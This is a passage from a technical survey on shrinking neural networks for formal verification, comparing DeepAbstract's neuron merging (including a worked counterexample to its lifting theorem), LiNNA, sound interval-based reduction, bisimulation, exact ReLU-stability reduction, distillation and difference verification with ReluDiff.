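DeepAbstract, the method of Ashok and colleagues, starts from a finite set of inputs, such as training images. It works through the hidden layers in order, from the input side to the output side:

1. Run the network on all N inputs and record each neuron's outputs as a list of N numbers.
2. Sort these lists into k groups with k-means, an algorithm that tries to keep the squared distances within each group small.
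3. In each group, keep the neuron closest to the group's average, with its incoming weights unchanged, and delete the others.
4. Give the remaining neuron the sum of the group's outgoing weights.

A binary search looks for the smallest k that keeps the network's accuracy above a chosen threshold.

Suppose three neurons output (1, 0, 2), (0.9, 0, 2.1) and (0, 3, 0) on three inputs. The first two form a group because their outputs are similar. If their outgoing weights are 2 and 5, the method can keep the first neuron and give it an outgoing weight of 7. On the first input, the two neurons contributed 2·1 + 5·0.9 = 6.5 to the next layer, and the merged neuron contributes 7. The error of 0.5 is the deleted neuron's weight times the difference between the two neurons' outputs.

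Unlike one-sided merging, this method requires no property and works with any number of outputs, so one merged network can serve many queries. It does need data, and Ashok and colleagues did not test it on ACAS Xu, partly because the training data for those networks is hard to obtain.

### Error bounds and lifted proofs

For each deleted neuron, Ashok and colleagues define ε as the Euclidean distance between its outputs on the sample inputs and those of its replacement. In the example, ε is √(0.1² + 0.1²), or about 0.14. The two neurons' outputs never differ by more than ε on any one sample input. The error in a layer is at most the previous layer's error multiplied by the weights, plus the new ε. This bound applies only to the sample inputs.

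A second bound is meant to cover perturbed inputs. It multiplies the weight matrices of all the layers, applies the product to the perturbation, and adds the error from merging. The bound is wrong as stated because weights of opposite sign can cancel. For example, suppose a network computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), no neurons are merged, and x moves from 0 to 1. The product of the weights is 1·1 + 1·(−1) = 0, so the bound is 0, but the output rises from 0 to 1. Replacing every weight with its absolute value would make the bound correct but looser.

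Ashok and colleagues expected this bound to be too coarse for most purposes, so they also proposed a way to transfer, or lift, a proof from the merged network to the original. They used DeepPoly, a sound but incomplete verifier that computes a lower and an upper bound for every neuron over a given region. Lifting recomputes the bounds layer by layer and widens each one by ε before multiplying it by the merged weights.

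In their example, DeepPoly bounds one output of the merged network between 5 and 13 and the other between 0 and 4, so the first is always larger. Lifting these bounds to the original network lowers the first output's minimum to 5 − 2ε and raises the second's maximum to 4 + ε, so the first is still guaranteed to be larger only if ε is below 1/3.

### A counterexample to the lifting theorem

Contrary to the lifting theorem, the lifted bounds do not always contain the bounds that DeepPoly would have computed on the original network. A counterexample is the network y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) with sample inputs 0 and 1. Its two hidden neurons agree on both samples, so DeepAbstract merges them with ε = 0. Their outgoing weights, 1 and −1, add up to 0.

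| x | ReLU(x) | ReLU(2x − 1) | Original output | Merged output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (sample) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 (sample) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 | −0.5 | 0 |

The merged weight and ε are both 0, so the lifted lower and upper bounds are both 0 on the region from 0.5 to 1.5 around the sample x = 1. The original output ranges from −0.5 to 0.5 on that region. The lifted proof would show that y never exceeds 0.1, which is false at x = 0.5. The theorem therefore does not hold, and lifting a property this way does not prove it for the original network.

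The argument makes two separate mistakes. One is that ε measures the distance between neurons only on the samples, but the proof needs a bound on that distance throughout the region. This alone breaks the theorem, even when no weights cancel. If both outgoing weights are 1, the merged network outputs 2·ReLU(x), which ranges from 1 to 3 in the region, while the original network outputs 3x − 1 there, which ranges from 0.5 to 3.5.

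The other mistake is that the proof treats the positive part of a sum of weights as the sum of their positive parts. For weights of 1 and −1, the positive part of the sum is 0, but the sum of the positive parts is 1. A better ε would therefore not fix the first example. The two neurons differ by at most 0.5 in the region, but multiplying 0.5 by a merged weight of 0 still adds nothing.

A correct version follows from writing the original sum in a different way. If the neurons h₁ and h₂ have outgoing weights a and b, then

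a·h₁ + b·h₂ = (a + b)·h₁ + b·(h₂ − h₁).

The first term is what the merged network computes. The second is the error, which is at most |b| times the largest difference between the neurons over the region. In the example, this gives a range of −0.5 to 0.5, which is exact. We can still use the data to choose which neurons to merge, because a poor choice only reduces precision once we have bounded the difference by other means. But bounding it over a region requires analyzing the original neurons, which merging was supposed to avoid.

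### The lifting experiment

Ashok and colleagues tested lifting on an MNIST network with six hidden layers of 300 neurons each, using robustness queries for 200 images. DeepPoly alone proved 197 of them in 48 minutes. The table gives the results after merging and lists the neurons removed from the third to sixth layers, in order. "Lifted" is the number of images for which the lifted bounds proved robustness.

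| Neurons removed per layer | Share of all neurons | Lifted | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15, 25, 100, 100 | 13.3% | 195 | 36 |
| 15, 50, 100, 100 | 14.7% | 195 | 36 |
| 25, 25, 100, 100 | 13.9% | 190 | 36 |
| 25, 50, 100, 100 | 15.3% | 190 | 36 |
| 25, 100, 100, 100 | 18.1% | 63 | 35 |
| 50, 100, 100, 100 | 19.4% | 0 | 34 |

At best, removing 14.7% of the neurons reduced the running time by a quarter. DeepPoly took almost all of the 36 minutes, while clustering and merging together took 13 seconds and lifting took 5 seconds.

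Because of the errors in the theorem, the results counted in the "lifted" column are not proofs. Most of them are still true, since DeepPoly proved 197 of the 200 images robust directly, so at least 192 of the 195 lifted results must be correct. The first error may also have had little effect here, because the distance ε sums differences over all the samples and is probably often larger than the difference between two neurons near any one image. The sign error is harder to dismiss, since trained networks have many weights with opposite signs.

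The drop from 190 to 0 shows how quickly the error terms grow. Removing another 25 neurons from the third layer and 50 from the fourth made every lifted bound useless, although DeepPoly could still prove robustness of the merged network itself for 196 images. An error in an early layer passes through the weights of every later layer, so merging near the input does the most damage. Ashok and colleagues suggest using CEGAR to restore the neurons whose lifted bounds are too loose, but they did not try this.

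Using the merged network in place of the original avoids lifting altogether, because a proof about the merged network is then a proof about the system in use. On a network with six layers of 1,000 neurons, DeepPoly timed out after an hour on the original but finished in under 21 minutes on the merged version. This is probably the more useful result for anyone who is free to replace the network.

### Linear combinations instead of single representatives

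K-means merges two neurons only if their outputs are nearly equal, so it does not detect when one neuron's outputs are a linear combination of those of several others. Suppose three neurons have the outputs A = (1, 2, 0), B = (0, 1, 1) and C = (2, 5, 1) on three inputs. No two of these lists are close, but C = 2A + B, so LiNNA, the tool developed by Chau and colleagues, can delete C. If C has an outgoing weight of 3, the tool adds 2·3 = 6 to A's outgoing weight and 3 to B's, which leaves the sums received by the next layer unchanged on all three inputs.

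The tool has to choose which neurons to keep (the basis) and how to combine them. Chau and colleagues tried two ways of choosing the basis. A greedy search repeatedly deletes the neuron that the remaining ones can best replace, while a faster rule keeps the neurons whose outputs vary most across the data. To combine the neurons, they compared linear programming with orthogonal projection, the standard least-squares method. On an MNIST network with three layers of 100 neurons, projection took 47 seconds on average with the greedy search, while linear programming took 5,130 seconds. With the faster rule, projection took about one second and was only slightly less accurate than with the greedy search. They recommend this last version.

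However, the faster rule depends on the scale of the neurons. Rescaling a neuron by a factor of 4 leaves the network's function unchanged but multiplies the variance of the neuron's output by 16. Whether the rule keeps a neuron may therefore depend on the arbitrary scale the neuron acquired in training. Rescaling all the neurons to the same variance would remove this problem, but it would also remove the differences in variance that the rule relies on.

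Chau and colleagues measured how much accuracy each method kept as it deleted more neurons. On the network with three layers of 100 neurons, LiNNA kept more accuracy than DeepAbstract at every size they tried, and it took seconds while DeepAbstract took minutes. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small images of clothing), accuracy stayed fairly stable until about 60% of the neurons were deleted. On CIFAR-10, it began to fall earlier.

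In experiments, two methods that use neurons' weights generally preserved accuracy less well than DeepAbstract and the standard LiNNA, which use neurons' behaviour. One was δ-bisimulation, which groups neurons whose incoming weights and biases differ by at most δ. The other was a version of LiNNA that looks for linear combinations of weights. On networks with four layers of at least 400 neurons, LiNNA could delete 80% of the neurons without a significant loss of accuracy, compared with 55% for bisimulation.

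This is expected, since neurons with different weights can do the same job. But accuracy on typical images is a different goal from a guarantee for every input in a region. Merging the two neurons in the counterexample above does not hurt accuracy if inputs near 0.5 never occur, but it is still a mistake for verification.

### Deleting too much and then refining

LiNNA can also restore deleted neurons. Chau and colleagues treat an input as a counterexample if the smaller network gives it a different label from the original, and they compared three rules for choosing which neuron to restore:

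- The difference rule restores the neuron whose own output is furthest from that of the linear combination that replaced it.
- The gradient rule also takes into account how changing the neuron would affect the network's output.
- The look-ahead rule tries restoring each deleted neuron in turn and keeps the one that brings the output closest to the original.

On networks reduced by half, the look-ahead rule needed the fewest neurons to correct a label, with a median of one or two. The difference rule needed the most, but it took less than a second per counterexample on average, compared with about four seconds for look-ahead.

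The ranking changed when Chau and colleagues measured accuracy on the test set instead. They took an MNIST network with five layers of 100 neurons, deleted more neurons than necessary, and then refined the network by restoring 10% of the original number. With the difference rule, the refined network was more accurate than one reduced directly to the same size. The other two rules did not give this advantage.

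The look-ahead rule probably does worse here because it fits only the current input. It restores mostly first-layer neurons, where one change can affect the whole output, and the smallest repair for one image may not help with others. The CEGAR loops for merged networks have the same problem, since removing one spurious counterexample may leave nearby ones. Some of the difference rule's advantage may also come from the additional inputs it uses, since the initial reduction used only training data.

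None of these experiments involved a verifier. Chau and colleagues do give an error bound, but like DeepAbstract's first bound it applies only to the sample inputs. It also grows very quickly with depth. Let ε now be the largest error from replacing a neuron in any one layer, λ the steepest slope of the activation function, ‖W‖ the size of the largest weight matrix, and η a measure of how much the replacements add to the weights. With L layers, counting input and output, the bound is

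b·(1 − a^(L−1))/(1 − a), where a = λ(‖W‖ + η) and b = λ‖W‖ε.

For ReLU, λ is 1. If ‖W‖ is 3, η is 1 and ε is 0.01, the bound for five hidden layers is about 41, which is far too large to be useful.

The bound also has a problem with signs. To compute η, Chau and colleagues add up the coefficients of each linear combination before taking absolute values. If a deleted neuron equals 10·z₁ − 10·z₂, its coefficients add up to 0 and it contributes nothing to η, even though an error of 0.1 in z₁ alone changes the combination by 1.

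In practice the errors were much smaller than the bound. For an MNIST network reduced by 30%, Chau and colleagues divided each neuron's error on test images by its largest error on the training data. The geometric mean of this ratio was very small, but for some neurons the largest ratio was above 1, so even ordinary test images can produce errors larger than any measured on the training data. A verifier has to consider the worst input in a region, which is a harder test than a sample of ordinary images.

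### Bounds over the whole region

Ladner and Althoff restore soundness by using bounds over the whole region instead of sample inputs. They delete only neurons that barely vary over the region and move those neurons' intervals into the next layer's biases. Each interval contains every value its neuron can take, so the next layer's bounds in the reduced network still contain its true values. Repeating this argument layer by layer proves that the reduced network over-approximates the original.

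Ladner and Althoff's method uses "merge buckets" to choose which neurons to merge. A bucket has a centre y and a tolerance δ, and it contains the neurons whose whole interval lies between y − δ and y + δ. Static buckets are centred on the values where the activation function levels off: 0 for ReLU, 0 and 1 for sigmoid, and −1 and 1 for tanh. Dynamic buckets are centred on the neurons' own intervals. Ladner and Althoff note that clustering like DeepAbstract's could also form the buckets, but they preferred a rule that takes less computation.

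The reduction happens during verification. The verifier, CORA, describes the possible values in a layer by a zonotope, a shape that keeps track of linear relations between neurons. For each hidden layer, it takes these steps:

1. Compute ordinary interval bounds for the next layer's neurons, which is fast.
2. Use the intervals to fill the buckets, and delete the neurons in them.
3. Pass the zonotope through the smaller layer that remains.

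This way, CORA never has to build a zonotope for the full layer.

The error in Ladner and Althoff's method depends on how much each deleted neuron varies, because each one adds its own interval times its own weight. The error is the same whether or not other neurons have similar values, although Ladner and Althoff describe the method as merging similar neurons. The method resembles NARv's freezing of neurons, except that it keeps both ends of the interval instead of one. Deleting every hidden neuron would reduce the whole calculation to interval arithmetic, so the method in effect uses intervals for the neurons that vary least and zonotopes for the rest.

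In the two-neuron counterexample, when x is between 0.5 and 1.5, ReLU(x) lies between 0.5 and 1.5 and ReLU(2x − 1) between 0 and 2. Deleting both neurons and using these intervals instead bounds the output between −1.5 and 1.5. These bounds are sound but three times as wide as the true range of −0.5 to 0.5, because the intervals omit the fact that the two neurons rise together. The corrected merging formula kept that relation and was exact. If the region shrinks to 0.9 to 1.1, the interval bounds shrink to −0.3 and 0.3, which may be good enough.

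The method should therefore work best on small regions, which most of the experiments used. With a perturbation of 0.01 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, only 5% to 15% of the neurons remained on average in fully connected MNIST networks with two, four and six layers of 256 neurons, and CORA could still verify all the images. Ladner and Althoff note that DeepAbstract keeps 80% to 90% of the neurons when it has to provide error bounds.

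The next table shows how the tolerance affects two MNIST networks with six layers of 200 neurons, for a perturbation of 0.005. "Proved" is the number of images CORA could verify on the reduced network, as a percentage of the number it could verify on the original.

| Tolerance δ | Sigmoid, neurons left | Sigmoid, proved | ReLU, neurons left | ReLU, proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 24% | 69% | 55% | 76% |
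| 0.01 | 37% | 99% | 55% | 100% |
| 0.001 | 51% | 100% | 56% | 100% |
| 0.0001 | 64% | 100% | 56% | 100% |

For the sigmoid network, a larger tolerance makes the network smaller, but fewer proofs succeed. The tolerance hardly affects the size of the ReLU network, because most of the deleted neurons have negative inputs throughout the region, so they always output zero and deleting them causes no error. With the largest tolerance, the ReLU network lost a quarter of its proofs without becoming noticeably smaller. Ladner and Althoff explain that errors from early layers widen the intervals in later ones, so fewer neurons there qualify for deletion.

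Users can set the share of neurons to keep and let a binary search find the matching tolerance δ. In the fully automatic version, CORA starts with a very small share and increases it whenever the proof fails, up to the original network. For one difficult MNIST image, keeping 30% of the neurons was enough. This is a form of abstraction refinement, but it doesn't use spurious counterexamples. A failed proof shows only that the network was too small, as in the very first method for the robot arm.

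### Images, aircraft and a quadrotor

Convolutional networks allow large reductions if the buckets are dynamic. Neighbouring pixels often have similar colours, but these colours need not be near the values where the activation function levels off. In a photograph of a truck from CIFAR-10, 21 buckets were enough to hold all 3,072 pixel values with a perturbation of 0.01. On three convolutional networks for CIFAR-10, the automatic version kept about 10% of the neurons on average. Ladner and Althoff also merged pixels in the input image before the first layer. On an MNIST network, this left an average of 28 of the 784 inputs, and the total time fell from 4.59 seconds to 0.78.

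ACAS Xu is harder because its properties cover much larger regions, in which neurons vary more. For the one property reported, 61% of the neurons remained and the time fell from 7.38 seconds to 4.21, a modest gain. Reducing the networks further can make the output ranges very wide. Boudardara and colleagues used interval weights to reduce ACAS Xu networks to ten neurons in total, and Ladner and Althoff note that the resulting output ranges had radii of up to 10^17.

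For ACAS Xu, CORA divided the input region into parts and used the same reduced network for all of them. This is sound because an interval that holds over a region also holds over every part of it. For the same reason, Ladner and Althoff could sometimes reuse a reduced neural controller for a quadrotor, a small aircraft with four rotors. The controller runs repeatedly as the aircraft settles at a given altitude. They enlarged the set of possible states at four seconds by a factor of 1.5 and reduced the controller for that set. They could then use the reduced controller in 60% of the remaining steps, and returned to the original whenever the aircraft's possible states left the enlarged set. DeepAbstract's merged networks are not tied to a region in this way, but they have no valid guarantee.

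### Proofs that a separate program can check

The errors in the lifting theorem show why it helps to have a machine check an abstraction. In 2025, Elboher and colleagues proposed combining two proofs, one about the abstract network and one about the abstraction. Their example uses Ladner and Althoff's reduction, with CORA building the reduced network and Marabou verifying it.

The checker verifies the proof about the abstraction layer by layer. It confirms that the remaining weights are the original ones with the deleted neurons' rows and columns removed, and that the interval added to the next layer's biases equals the sum of the deleted neurons' bounds multiplied by their outgoing weights. In the paper's example, three deleted neurons have bounds [0, 0], [0, 0] and [0.09, 0.11] and outgoing weights 1, 1 and −5, so the interval must be [−0.55, −0.45]. The checker can use exact arithmetic,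 which avoids rounding errors.

Marabou normally takes a single number for each bias. An interval can be encoded by replacing the neuron's equation with two inequalities, one for each end of the interval, or by adding a new input connected directly to the neuron with a weight of 1. In the example, this input may take any value from −0.55 to −0.45. With either method, Marabou can verify the reduced network without changes to its proof system.

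The two proofs are likely to differ greatly in size. The proof about the abstraction needs one step per layer, so it grows only in proportion to the network. Marabou's proof has a branch for every case split and can grow exponentially, so this is the proof that a smaller network should shorten. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2026) look for ways to make Marabou's proofs smaller. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues have built a formally verified checker for these proofs.

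A similar checker for DeepAbstract would need a proof that two merged neurons stay within ε of each other throughout the region. No such proof exists for ReLU(x) and ReLU(2x − 1) with ε = 0, so the checker would have rejected the merge.

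## Exact reduction, pruning and distillation compared with sound abstraction

How much we can infer about a large network from a proof about a smaller one depends on how the two are related. DeepAbstract's merged networks resemble the original on sample data, which is the weakest relation in this table.

| Relation of the small network to the large one | A property proved on the small network | A counterexample on the small network |
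|---|---|---|
| Equal at every input | Holds for the large network | Is genuine |
| Equal on a region of inputs | Holds for the large network on that region | Is genuine if it lies in the region |
| Over-approximation on a region | Holds for the large network on that region | May be spurious |
| Similar on sample data | May fail on the large network | May be spurious |

If the large and small networks compute the same function, anything proved about the large one also holds for the small one, which isn't guaranteed with over-approximation. For example, the merged network 12·ReLU(4x₁ − x₂) can output 48, although the original three-neuron network never exceeds 31, so the merged network would be a poor replacement for the original in use.

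### Bisimulation

In computer science, a bisimulation groups states of a system that behave alike at every step. Prabhakar (2021), in *Bisimulations for Neural Network Reduction*, applies the idea to neurons. Neurons in the same layer can share a group if they have:

- the same activation function
- the same bias
- the same total incoming weight from each group in the previous layer

The individual weights can differ, because all the neurons in a group have the same value. In Prabhakar's example, two neurons in the first hidden layer form a group. One neuron in the second layer weights them 1 and 3, and another weights them 2 and 2. If the group's shared value is v, both second-layer neurons receive 4v from it. Their other inputs match too, so they also form a group.

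To build the smaller network, we replace each group with one neuron and add up the group's outgoing weights. The smaller network gives the same output as the original on every input. This holds for any signs of the values and any shape of activation function, so it also covers tanh and Leaky ReLU, which were a problem for interval weights.

Prabhakar's algorithm for finding the groups starts with one group per layer and separates neurons with different biases or activation functions. It then keeps splitting any group whose members have different total incoming weights from some group in the previous layer. Like CEGAR, it starts with a coarse grouping and refines it, but it uses the weights to choose the splits and needs no verifier.

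As printed, the algorithm also puts all the network's inputs in one group. It would then merge ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂) and ReLU(2x₁ + x₂), since both have a total weight of 3. The result would be correct only where x₁ = x₂. Giving each input its own group avoids this. The algorithm then finds the smallest network that this kind of merging can produce, though a smaller equivalent network may exist. For example, it does not merge ReLU(x) and ReLU(4x), because their weights differ.

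Training rarely produces exactly equal weights, so Prabhakar also defines a δ-bisimulation, in which biases and total weights within a group may differ by up to δ. The reduced network then depends on which neuron's weights we keep from each group. There may also be no single best grouping. If three neurons have incoming weights of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 and δ is 0.2, the middle neuron can merge with either of the others, but the three can't all merge together.

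The reduced network is no longer equal to the original, so Prabhakar derives an error bound. For an activation function whose slope never exceeds 1 and a network with k layers after the input, it is

b·((2a)^k − 1)/(2a − 1).

(The published theorem has 2/a, but its derivation gives 2a.) The value a is the number of neurons in the widest layer times the largest weight, and b is δ times a factor that depends on the number of groups and the size of the neurons' values. For an ACAS Xu network whose largest weight is 1, a is 50 and k is 7, so the bound is about 10^12 times b. Since b is at least δ, even a δ of 0.001 gives a bound of at least about a billion.

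The bound is large, but it can also be too low. Prabhakar assumes that neuron values never exceed a fixed multiple of the input values, which is false for neurons with biases. For example, ReLU(x + 100) outputs 100 at x = 0. Suppose this neuron feeds two others with weights 1 and 1 + δ, and the network adds their outputs. Merging those two causes an error of 100δ at x = 0, but the bound is only about 21δ. Using the largest value that any neuron in either network can take would fix this.

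Prabhakar reports no experiments. The δ-bisimulation that Chau and colleagues tested is a stricter version, which compares individual weights instead of totals.

### Neurons that are always on or always off

Equality on a region is easier to achieve than equality everywhere, because the input to a ReLU neuron may never change sign there. If the input is never positive, the neuron always outputs zero and we can delete it. If the input is never negative, the ReLU does nothing and the neuron is linear.

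The three-neuron network y = 3v₁ + 5v₂ + 4v₃ has one neuron of each kind when both inputs lie between 0.5 and 1.

| Neuron | Input to the ReLU | Range | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| v₁ | x₁ − 2x₂ | −1.5 to 0 | Always off |
| v₂ | 4x₁ − x₂ | 1 to 3.5 | Always on |
| v₃ | 2x₁ − 3x₂ | −2 to 0.5 | Unstable |

We can delete v₁ and replace 5v₂ with 20x₁ − 5x₂. This leaves y = 20x₁ − 5x₂ + 4·ReLU(2x₁ − 3x₂), which equals the original throughout the region. At (1, 0), outside the region, the reduced network outputs 28 and the original outputs 31.

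The reduced network needs a direct connection from the inputs to the output. Without one, we can remove an always-on neuron only if its weights are a linear combination of the weights of other always-on neurons. For example, ReLU(8x₁ − 2x₂ + 1) equals 2v₂ + 1 on this region, so we could replace it with v₂ and a change of bias. If every neuron in a layer is always on, the layer is linear and we can fold it into the next one.

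*Lossless Compression of Deep Neural Networks* (Serra, Kumar and Ramalingam, 2020) combines these steps in an algorithm called LEO, which uses mixed integer linear programming to check whether each neuron's input can be positive or negative. They tested it on MNIST networks with two hidden layers, and the region was all images with pixel values from 0 to 1. The table shows averages for layers of 100 neurons. The penalty is ℓ1 regularization, which pushes weights towards zero during training.

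| Penalty | Accuracy | Neurons removed, of 200 | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.00% | 0 | 0% |
| 0.0001 | 98.14% | 29.7 | 14.9% |
| 0.0005 | 97.14% | 61.6 | 30.8% |

Networks trained without the penalty had no stable neurons. With the strongest penalty, 77.5% of the neurons were stable, but LEO removed only the always-off ones, because none of the always-on neurons had weights that were a linear combination of the others'.

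LEO solves separate optimization problems for each neuron, which takes too long on larger networks. *Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability* (Serra, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) replaces these with a single problem. Showing that a neuron is unstable is much easier than proving it stable, because it takes only two inputs, one that turns the neuron on and one that turns it off. The solver therefore looks for inputs that each reveal new behaviour in as many neurons as possible. When no input can reveal new behaviour, all the neurons not yet shown to be unstable are stable.

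The new method was a median of 83 times faster on MNIST and 183 times faster on CIFAR-10. It removed about 20% of the neurons and 40% of the connections from sufficiently large MNIST networks, which were as accurate as ones trained without the penalty. On CIFAR-10 it removed up to 56% of the connections. It still can't handle very large networks.

They also tried skipping the proof and treating a neuron as stable if it never changed sign on the training images. This classed 32% to 42% of neurons as stable, depending on the dataset, and test images contradicted only about 1% of those classifications. This may be good enough for compression, but each wrong classification breaks the equality that a proof would need. Testing can't find all the wrong classifications, because the region also contains images unlike the data.

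Much less can be removed from ACAS Xu networks. *Simplifying Neural Networks using Formal Verification* (Gokulanathan, Feldsher et al., 2019) ran each of the 45 networks on 20,000 random inputs and found 1,069 neurons that were never active on those inputs. It then used Marabou to check whether any input could activate each of these neurons, with a four-hour limit per query. Marabou proved that 535 were always inactive, found inputs that activated 15, and timed out on 519. The 535 neurons are 4% of all neurons in the 45 networks, and the most removed from any one network was 29 of 300.

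These proofs don't strictly establish equality, because Marabou can't express the condition "not zero". Gokulanathan and colleagues instead checked whether a neuron's output could reach 0.01, so a neuron that passes might still output 0.005. They tried several thresholds and got almost the same neurons each time, which suggests that most of them are always off.

Exact reduction probably speeds up verification by less than it shrinks the network. A verifier splits only on unstable neurons, and deleting stable ones leaves all the unstable ones. In the three-neuron example, the network has one unstable neuron before and after the reduction. Each case takes less computation in the smaller network, but the number of possible cases is the same. Proving that the neurons are stable also takes verification time, though simple interval bounds may be enough on a small region.

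### Smaller regions and looser kinds of equality

Over the full region, where both inputs range from 0 to 1, all three neurons in the example are unstable, so none can be removed. Dividing the region makes exact reduction possible in some parts. Lahav and Katz (2021), in *Pruning and Slicing Neural Networks using Formal Verification*, applied this approach to ACAS Xu.

On the whole input domain, they could remove only 4.2% of the neurons, counting both always-on and always-off ones. They then cut the domain into 32,768 equal boxes and ran their full procedure on a random sample of 50, removing 82.5% of the neurons on average. The network became completely linear on some boxes, while on one the procedure removed only 58% of the neurons.

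Some of these removals change the network's output. Neurons that were always on or always off made up 70.2 of the 82.5 percentage points. Most of the rest were neurons whose removal changes the scores but never changes which advisory wins. After such a removal, a proof that the reduced network gives the same advisory throughout the box carries over to the original, but a proof that some score stays below a threshold doesn't. This looser condition allows the removal of unstable neurons, which does reduce the number of cases.

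Lahav and Katz also replaced some unstable ReLUs with straight lines. If a neuron's input lies between −1 and 1, for example, the line 0.5z + 0.25 is never more than 0.25 away from ReLU(z). The error is smaller when one end of the range is close to zero, but the errors add up and later weights multiply them. Over the whole domain, allowing an error of 0.01 per neuron only raised the share removed from 4.2% to 4.9%, and the bound on the output error was 525. With 0.001 per neuron, the share was 4.6% and the bound was 2.64. Lahav and Katz acknowledge that these bounds are far from tight.

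Slicing produces a separate small network for every box, which suits a system with plenty of storage and little time to compute. It works for ACAS Xu because ACAS Xu has only five inputs. Halving the range of each of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image once would produce 2^784 boxes.

### Why pruning and distillation carry no proof

Engineers usually shrink networks by methods that don't aim to preserve exactly the same outputs. Pruning deletes connections or neurons that seem unimportant, often those with small weights, and then retrains what remains. Distillation trains a new, smaller network (the student) to reproduce the outputs of the original (the teacher). Engineers judge both methods by the results on data.

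Two networks that agree on a dataset can differ by any amount on other inputs, as the counterexample to DeepAbstract's lifting theorem showed. Chau and colleagues conclude that verifying a pruned or distilled network does not help verify the original. Distillation doesn't even provide a correspondence between neurons that a later proof could use.

The size of a weight is also a poor guide to its importance. Serra and colleagues compared their exact method with pruning by weight size and found that some connections with no effect on the output were among the last 1% that pruning would delete. When both methods deleted the same number of connections, pruning kept on average 18% of those the exact method had proved harmless to remove, and deleted others instead.

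Average accuracy can hide the damage done by compression. Serra and colleagues cite earlier research in which compression reduced accuracy much more on some classes than on others, did the most harm on images that were already difficult for the original network, and made networks less robust to noise and adversarial examples. Most verification queries on images concern robustness, so a pruned network is likely to differ from its source in the property being verified.

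### Verifying and deploying the small network

When a proof about the small network doesn't carry over to the large one, one option is to use the small network instead. Shriver, Xu and colleagues (2019) built a tool for this, R4V, in *Refactoring Neural Networks for Verification*. R4V deletes or shrinks layers as the user specifies and trains the resulting network by distillation.

The method was tried on DAVE-2, a network that computes a car's steering angle from a camera image. The verifier, Neurify, had to check ten properties, each requiring the angle to stay within 10 degrees of the correct one when no pixel value changes by more than 2.

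| Version of DAVE-2 | Neurons | Mean squared difference from the original | Properties proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 82,669 | 0 | 0 |
| Without two fully connected layers | 81,405 | 0.003 | 10 |
| Without two convolutional layers | 77,933 | 0.005 | 6 |
| Without four convolutional layers | 56,621 | 0.008 | 10 |
| With only one computing layer left | 11 | 0.062 | 10 |

On the original network, Neurify averaged 5.6 hours per property and returned "unknown" every time. Removing two fully connected layers eliminated only 1.5% of the neurons, but Neurify then proved all ten properties in just under three hours each. The number of neurons clearly did not make the original hard to verify. The dense connections in fully connected layers may be part of the explanation. The smaller network also has new weights and may satisfy the properties by a wider margin.

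The network with 11 neurons passed every property in seconds, although it differed most from the original. If the angles are in radians, its typical difference is about 14 degrees, compared with about 3 degrees for the version with 81,405 neurons. These ten properties therefore don't measure how well a network steers, and the main evidence for deploying any of these versions is its error on test data.

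A second network, DroNet, steers a drone and has more than 475,000 neurons. The verifier Planet could not settle any property of the original network within 24 hours. R4V removed most of the layers and shrank the input image from 200 by 200 pixels to 10 by 10. Planet settled three properties of the smaller network and ran out of time or memory on the others.

One can fairly reply that a deployed network doesn't need any link to its source, and that the same is true of DeepAbstract's merged networks. The teacher is then just a source of training data. This is logically sound and avoids all the difficulties of abstraction.

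But the proof covers only the stated properties, on small regions around a few images. Everywhere else, engineers rely on tests and experience, which they have only for the original network. They have to repeat this work on the student, especially for rare classes and difficult inputs, where compression tends to do the most harm. They also need suitable training data and time for the distillation, which took about 11 hours per network in these experiments. An outside auditor can't use this approach, because they have to assess the network the company uses.

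### Bounding the difference

The other option is to prove that the two networks' outputs never differ by more than some ε on a region. If the small network's output stays below c − ε there, the large network's output stays below c. For a classifier, if each class's score differs by at most ε between the networks and the small network's top score always exceeds its other scores by more than 2ε, both networks choose the same class.

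An ordinary verifier can in principle find such an ε if we join the two networks into one that takes a single input and outputs the difference, but in practice this works badly. Paulsen, Wang and Wang (2020), in *ReluDiff*, joined a network to a copy of itself, so the true difference was always zero. The verifier DeepPoly could not prove that the difference was small, and another verifier, ReluVal, timed out after several hours.

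Both tools bound each network's neurons separately, without recording how the two networks' values are related. Suppose one network computes 2.1x and the other 2x, with x between −1 and 1. Subtracting the separate intervals gives a difference between −4.1 and 4.1, but the true difference is 0.1x, which is between −0.1 and 0.1.

ReluDiff pairs each neuron with its counterpart and tracks the difference between them. If paired neurons have values h and h′ and outgoing weights w and w′, their contributions to the next layer differ by

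w′h′ − wh = w′(h′ − h) + (w′ − w)h.

Both terms are small when the networks are similar, and a ReLU never increases a difference. For two identical networks, both terms are zero in every layer, so the proof takes one pass. If the bounds are too loose, ReluDiff tests some sample inputs for a real violation. If it finds none, it halves the region along the input that seems to affect the difference most, and tries again on each half. This is a form of abstraction refinement, although it doesn't use counterexamples to choose the split.

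Paulsen and colleagues rounded the weights of 49 networks from 32 bits to 16 and tried to prove that the score of a chosen class or advisory barely changed. With a limit of 30 minutes per problem, their tool ReluDiff solved 745 of 842 problems, ReluVal solved 413, and DeepPoly solved fewer still. For one ACAS Xu property, ReluDiff finished all 42 networks in 47 seconds, while ReluVal spent more than six hours and left eight unsettled. On an MNIST network with four layers of 1,024 neurons, ReluDiff solved only 22 of 100 problems when every pixel could change by 3 grey levels out of 255.

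Rounding is a mild change that keeps the number of neurons the same. ReluDiff requires both networks to have the same structure. It can handle pruned connections and deleted neurons by treating their weights as zero, but it can't pair up the neurons of a student that has fewer layers than its teacher. Later tools relax some of the other limits. According to the survey *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* (2022), NeuroDiff computes tighter bounds on the differences, and DiffRNN extends the approach to recurrent networks.

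Bounding the difference between the large and small networks requires analyzing both, so it is an indirect way to prove a single property of the large one. It makes more sense if one bound can be used to prove many properties on the same region, or if engineers have already validated the large network and want to transfer that confidence to a smaller version.

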